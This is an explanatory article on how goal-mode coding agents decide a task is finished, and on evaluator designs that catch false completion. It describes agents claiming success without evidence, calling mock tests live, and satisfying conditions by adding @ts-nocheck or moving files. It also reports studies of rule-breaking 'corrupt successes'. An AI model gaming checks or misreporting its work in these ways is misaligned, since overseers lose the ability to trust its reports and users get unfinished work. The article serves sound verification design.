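Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* gives an example in which the first judge relies only on the agent's reply. The agent has to create four files, one in each turn. After the fourth turn it replies that all four exist, and the judge ends the goal as achieved. If another program had deleted the second file, the agent could have sent the same reply, and the judge could not have detected the deletion. The length limit adds another risk, because if the agent admits a gap at the start of a long reply, the judge may not see it.

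Users can make Hermes stricter with a completion contract, which states the outcome, how to verify it, what must not change, which files are in scope and when to stop and ask. The judge then counts the goal as met only on concrete evidence, such as a command result. But the judge still gets that evidence from the agent's reply, so an agent that misquotes a result can pass.

A judge that reads the whole conversation can compare the agent's claims with the original tool output. OpenHands prompts its judge to look for authoritative evidence, such as file contents and test results, and sends the agent a list of whatever is missing. This works only if the judge notices when the evidence doesn't support a claim, and Advani found that models given whole transcripts were not much better than chance at spotting false claims of success. A correct test result can mislead even a careful judge if the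 agent has edited the code since the test ran.

In OpenAI's Codex, the model doing the work also decides whether the task is done. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes the goal text as both the starting prompt and the criterion for that decision. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition.

To make that confidence harder to reach, Codex adds a hidden message whenever it starts another turn. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's analysis of the source code, reproduces much of this message. The message instructs the model to treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the objective, and verify them against the current state. This audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". The model must also not redefine success to fit the work it has already done. It reports its decision through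 a tool that can set the goal's status only to `complete` or `blocked`.

Codex's model can open any file, unlike the evaluators in Claude Code and OpenHands. But it judges its own work, and it may lose the audit instruction or follow it badly. According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), the first version could lose the audit requirements when Codex replaced part of an overly long conversation with a summary. The model might then treat passing tests as proof that it had finished. Vaughan mentions a proposed fix that would add the audit message again after each summary.

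A script can check the work without relying on anyone's account of it. Claude Code can run one through a Stop hook, a setting that triggers a check whenever the agent finishes a turn. Hermes has a version called a quality gate, which runs commands chosen by the user before the judge reads anything. If a command fails, Hermes skips the judge and sends the error output to the agent. It reruns the failed gate after the next turn instead of reusing the old result.

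### A migration that skips two files

Suppose the owner of a web shop wants all 40 JavaScript files in `src` converted to TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript whose compiler checks that values have the right type. An agent converts 38 of them but skips `tax.js` and `refund.js` in `src/legacy`. The project's `allowJs` setting lets the compiler accept JavaScript files without checking their types, so the compiler reports no errors. The tests pass, and the agent writes that the migration is complete.

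OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* gives "Implement the plan in this Markdown file" as an example of a weak goal. This goal is procedural. If the shop's plan lists only the 38 files because its author overlooked the `legacy` folder, the agent has still done everything in the plan, and even an evaluator with perfect information would have to return "met".

OpenAI's *Prompting* gives a second condition. It asks Codex to migrate a codebase to TypeScript so that the app compiles in strict mode without explicit `any` types, which switch off type checking for a value. The condition describes a result, but its most easily measured part is already true of the unfinished project.

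Anthropic recommends stating one measurable end state, the check that proves it, and the constraints that matter. For the shop, a condition of this kind could be:

```
/goal Every source file under src is TypeScript.
Proof: `find src -name "*.js"` prints nothing, and
  `npx tsc --noEmit` and `npm test` both exit 0.
Constraints: no file under tests changes, and strict mode stays on.
```

The first command lists any remaining JavaScript files, the second runs the compiler, and the third runs the tests. An exit code of 0 means a command succeeded.

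The evaluators' designs suggest how they should respond to the run with two skipped files. The conversation contains the compiler and test output, but no list of files.

| Evaluator | "Compiles in strict mode" | Condition with a stated check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the last reply | Accepts the agent's claim | Asks for the missing output, or accepts a claim that no JavaScript files remain |
| Second model with the conversation | Probably accepts, since the compiler succeeded | Not yet met, because nobody has run `find` |
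| Working agent | Depends on whether it decides to list the files | Runs `find` and discovers the two files |
| Script with the stated commands | Accepts, if it runs only the compiler and the tests | Rejects and prints the two file names |

The improvement comes mostly from `find`, the only command whose output depends on whether the migration is finished. The second model needs no information about the skipped files. If it requires the missing `find` output, the agent runs the command in its next turn, and the output shows the skipped files.

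The script checks this condition most reliably, but someone who understands the condition has to write it. The owner may also want a model to judge requirements that no command tests, such as whether the new types are sensible. Hermes allows both, because its judge reads the reply only after all gates have passed.

### When the migration cannot be completed

Now suppose the shop bought `tax.js` from another company and is not allowed to change it. The owner adds this rule to the constraints, so no permitted sequence of actions can satisfy the whole condition.

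| Product | Response to the obstacle |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The evaluator can return "impossible" after any turn, which ends the goal as failed. |
| Codex | The model may set `blocked` only if the same obstacle has persisted for at least three consecutive goal turns. |
| Hermes | The judge can return `blocked`, which pauses the goal until the user rewrites or resumes it. |
| OpenHands | The loop continues until it reaches its cap on iterations. |

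Claude Code can avoid useless turns here, but one mistaken verdict can end a goal that was still possible. Codex's rule protects against giving up at the first setback, but in this case it also adds two turns in which the agent might edit the file anyway. In Hermes, `blocked` also covers goals that need a decision from the user, so pausing the goal is better than deleting it. The owner can change "every source file" to "every source file except `tax.js`" and let the agent continue.

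Hermes runs its gates before its judge. If a goal is impossible, a gate that lists JavaScript files will fail every time, so the judge never returns `blocked`. By default, Hermes pauses the goal after three failed retries. The owner then learns that a command keeps failing, but has to work out why.

An agent that reaches a turn or token limit should also record its goal as unfinished, rather than achieved or impossible, as Hermes and Codex do. Hermes allows 20 turns by default and then pauses the goal. Codex can give a goal a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. When the budget runs out, Codex changes the status to budget-limited and asks the model to summarise its progress and the remaining work.

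In Claude Code, the user puts the limit into the condition, and Anthropic suggests the wording "or stop after 20 turns". Read literally, the success condition `s` becomes "the migration is finished, or 20 turns have passed". An evaluator could return "met" at turn 20 with two files still unconverted, and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved. In CAN, the limit would belong in the failure condition `f`. A user can reduce the risk by asking for a list of unfinished work at the limit and by reading the evaluator's reason as well as its verdict.

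### Measured effects and costs

A completion check could raise true success by sending unfinished work back to the agent and lower false success by rejecting unsupported claims of completion. The guides from Anthropic, Nous Research and OpenHands explain how their checks work but give no rates for either effect.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related addition, a critic. Four models were given 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. A hidden formal model determined whether each action was possible and whether the final state satisfied the goal. When the models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Agents that acted step by step through tools solved at most 40%, although they could have made the same plan first and then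 carried it out. Adding a critic to ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, did not improve the results. The systems recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes.

Most of the failed runs with tools failed because the agent tried an action whose preconditions did not hold, which ended the run under the test's rules. A check at the end of a run comes too late to prevent these failures. When a coding agent's command fails, it often changes nothing and the agent can correct it in the next turn, so the result may understate how much a check helps coding agents. The agents in the test also changed the state far more often than they inspected it, so their transcripts would have given a reviewer little evidence about the current state.

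A critic also differs from an external test. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models made their plans worse by criticising them, whereas sound external verifiers, which accept only valid plans, improved them. A compiler and a test suite are closer to such a verifier than a second model is, but only for the properties they cover.

Anthropic describes the cost of the evaluation as typically negligible compared with that of the working turns, and a verdict from Hermes's judge takes about 200 tokens of output. The extra work that a verdict causes costs more. If Hermes's judge does not recognise that a goal is complete, the agent may continue until it has used all 20 turns. Hermes also continues when the judge breaks down, and OpenHands continues when it cannot read the judge's answer. These defaults prevent a technical fault from producing a false success, but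 they add turns and give an imperfect check more chances to accept a failure.

### Conditions that hold without the intended result

The agent in the migration could satisfy even the better condition without doing the remaining work. It could rename the two files from `.js` to `.ts` and add `@ts-nocheck` at the top of each, which tells the compiler not to check their types. The list of JavaScript files would then be empty, and the compiler and the tests would succeed. The owner can forbid `@ts-nocheck`, but the agent could instead move the files out of `src`. All the evaluators might return "met", because the condition would be true. The fault would lie in the condition, which doesn't fully describe the result the owner wants.

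Tests are also stand-ins of this kind. After its weak goal, OpenAI's white paper gives a stronger one, which is to port a software library, keep its public interface compatible and use the original unit tests as the check. Its example is a port of the library Rich to the programming language Rust. The original tests are a demanding standard because they were written for another purpose and the agent cannot easily dispute their results. But they cover only the behaviour someone thought to test, and a port could pass them all and still be slower or fail on unusual input. The stronger goal partly addresses this by also requiring the agent to document any differences.

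A test written by the agent is weaker evidence, because the agent also decides what the test covers. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complained that Codex had labelled tests as live when they used only mocks (simulated stand-ins for real services), and had described components as complete without running the live acceptance tests. A single user's report shows that this error can occur, but not how often.

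*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* describes how the security company Trail of Bits used Codex goals to look for bugs in widely used open-source software. The company's engineers observe that an agent can satisfy any outcome in ways the user did not intend. Codex tended to leave parts of a codebase unread even when explicitly asked to read everything, so they built `aicov`, a tool that records which lines Codex has read, rather than rely on Codex's own account of what it had read. They also ask Codex, before a run starts, to look for loopholes in the goal by imagining how a lazy model would satisfy it.

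The company's experience with the compression library zlib shows that adding a measurable requirement can also distract the agent. Codex kept returning to the same part of the code, so the engineers required it to cover more. Codex then concentrated on coverage and did a poor job of finding bugs. The engineers got much better results when they had it identify five promising areas first, then started a separate goal for each and one more for the rest of the code.

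Developers can test a completion condition before trusting it. Trail of Bits had Codex turn known vulnerabilities into automatic search rules, and accepted a rule only if it flagged the vulnerable version of a program and not the repaired one. The shop's owner could test the migration script in the same way. It should fail on the original code and on a copy with one file left unconverted. A script that runs only the compiler and the tests would wrongly pass that copy, and the owner would discover the gap before starting the agent.

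### Correct results reached by forbidden steps

An agent can also fully achieve its goal but do something it should not have done on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. The final state is correct, unlike in the false successes that Advani studied.

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with four tries at each task. They counted a success as clean only if it also passed six further checks. The agent's actions had to comply with the company's rules, and it had to describe those rules correctly, report data accurately and claim only the actions it had taken. It also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. In symbols, with *U* = 1 for a success in the benchmark and each *I* equal to 1 or 0,

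*U*′ = *U* · *I*₁ · *I*₂ · … · *I*₆

so one violation is enough to reduce the score to zero.

| Model and domain | Successes in the benchmark | Clean successes | Share of successes with a violation | All runs in which an action broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 16% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 27% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 23% |
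| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 50% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 64% |

The fourth column gives the study's main result, that between 27% and 78% of reported successes contained a violation. Counting only clean successes also changed the ranking of the models. In retail, Mistral had more successes than Kimi but fewer clean ones. GPT-5 succeeded on all four tries in 58% of the retail tasks but did so cleanly in only 24%, still the best result in the study.

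These percentages include more than forbidden actions. For example, telling a customer that a fare is non-refundable when the rules allow a refund counts as a violation even if every action was correct. The last column is closer to what most people would call breaking the rules, although it includes failed runs. Rule-breaking actions occurred in 9% of GPT-5's retail runs. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, they would make up only about 11% of its successes, so the rest of the 27% must come from false statements, misunderstood wishes or unanswered questions.

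GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own, with access to the rules, the expected actions and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues then examined all 131 airline successes in which it had found a violation, and confirmed the violation in about 94–95% of them, so GPT-5 seldom reported violations that weren't there in that domain. This check doesn't show how many violations it missed, so the true share of successes with violations could be higher.

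In a few runs, the benchmark's simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message in which it confirmed an action. The agent never carried out the action, but the run still counted as successful. A test of the final state cannot distinguish such accidental successes from competent work.

### Writing the rules into the condition

One remedy is to make the rules part of the condition, so that it holds only if the agent achieved the result and kept to the rules. An evaluator should then reject a corrupt success. Anthropic recommends constraints such as "no other test file is modified", and Hermes's contracts have a field for them.

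A script works well for rules about what must be the same at the end as at the beginning. It can, for example, compare the shop's test files with their original versions. Other rules concern the order of events. If an agent must ask a customer before cancelling a flight, the database looks the same afterwards whether or not the agent asked. A script that tests only the final state cannot enforce such a rule, and neither can a judge that reads only the last reply. An evaluator with the whole conversation can look for the question and the customer's answer if it examines every step.

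Even a perfect evaluator finds the violation only after the turn has ended. Once the agent has cancelled the flight without asking, no later action can make "the agent asked first" true. If the evaluator returned "not yet met", the agent would go back to work on a condition it could no longer satisfy. "Impossible" would be correct but would not restore the booking. Preventing an unapproved cancellation requires a check before the tool runs. Claude Code's permission settings provide this check. Setting a goal does not change them, so in Manual mode the agent still has to ask before any action the user has not already allowed. The user then has to be present to answer, which removes much of the benefit of an agent that works unattended.

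The remedy also depends on written rules. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect violations of the unwritten norms that experts follow. An experienced programmer would not change how `refund.js` rounds money amounts during a migration, but might never think to list this as a constraint. Trail of Bits adds newly discovered shortcuts to its next prompt, so each rule protects only the runs after somebody noticed the shortcut.

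The longer the list of rules, the more it matters how serious each violation is. A single condition treats an unanswered question the same as an unauthorised payment, since either makes the condition false. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by the risk they create. This could mean blocking an unauthorised payment before it happens, sending a missing answer back for correction, and leaving doubtful wording for the reader to judge.
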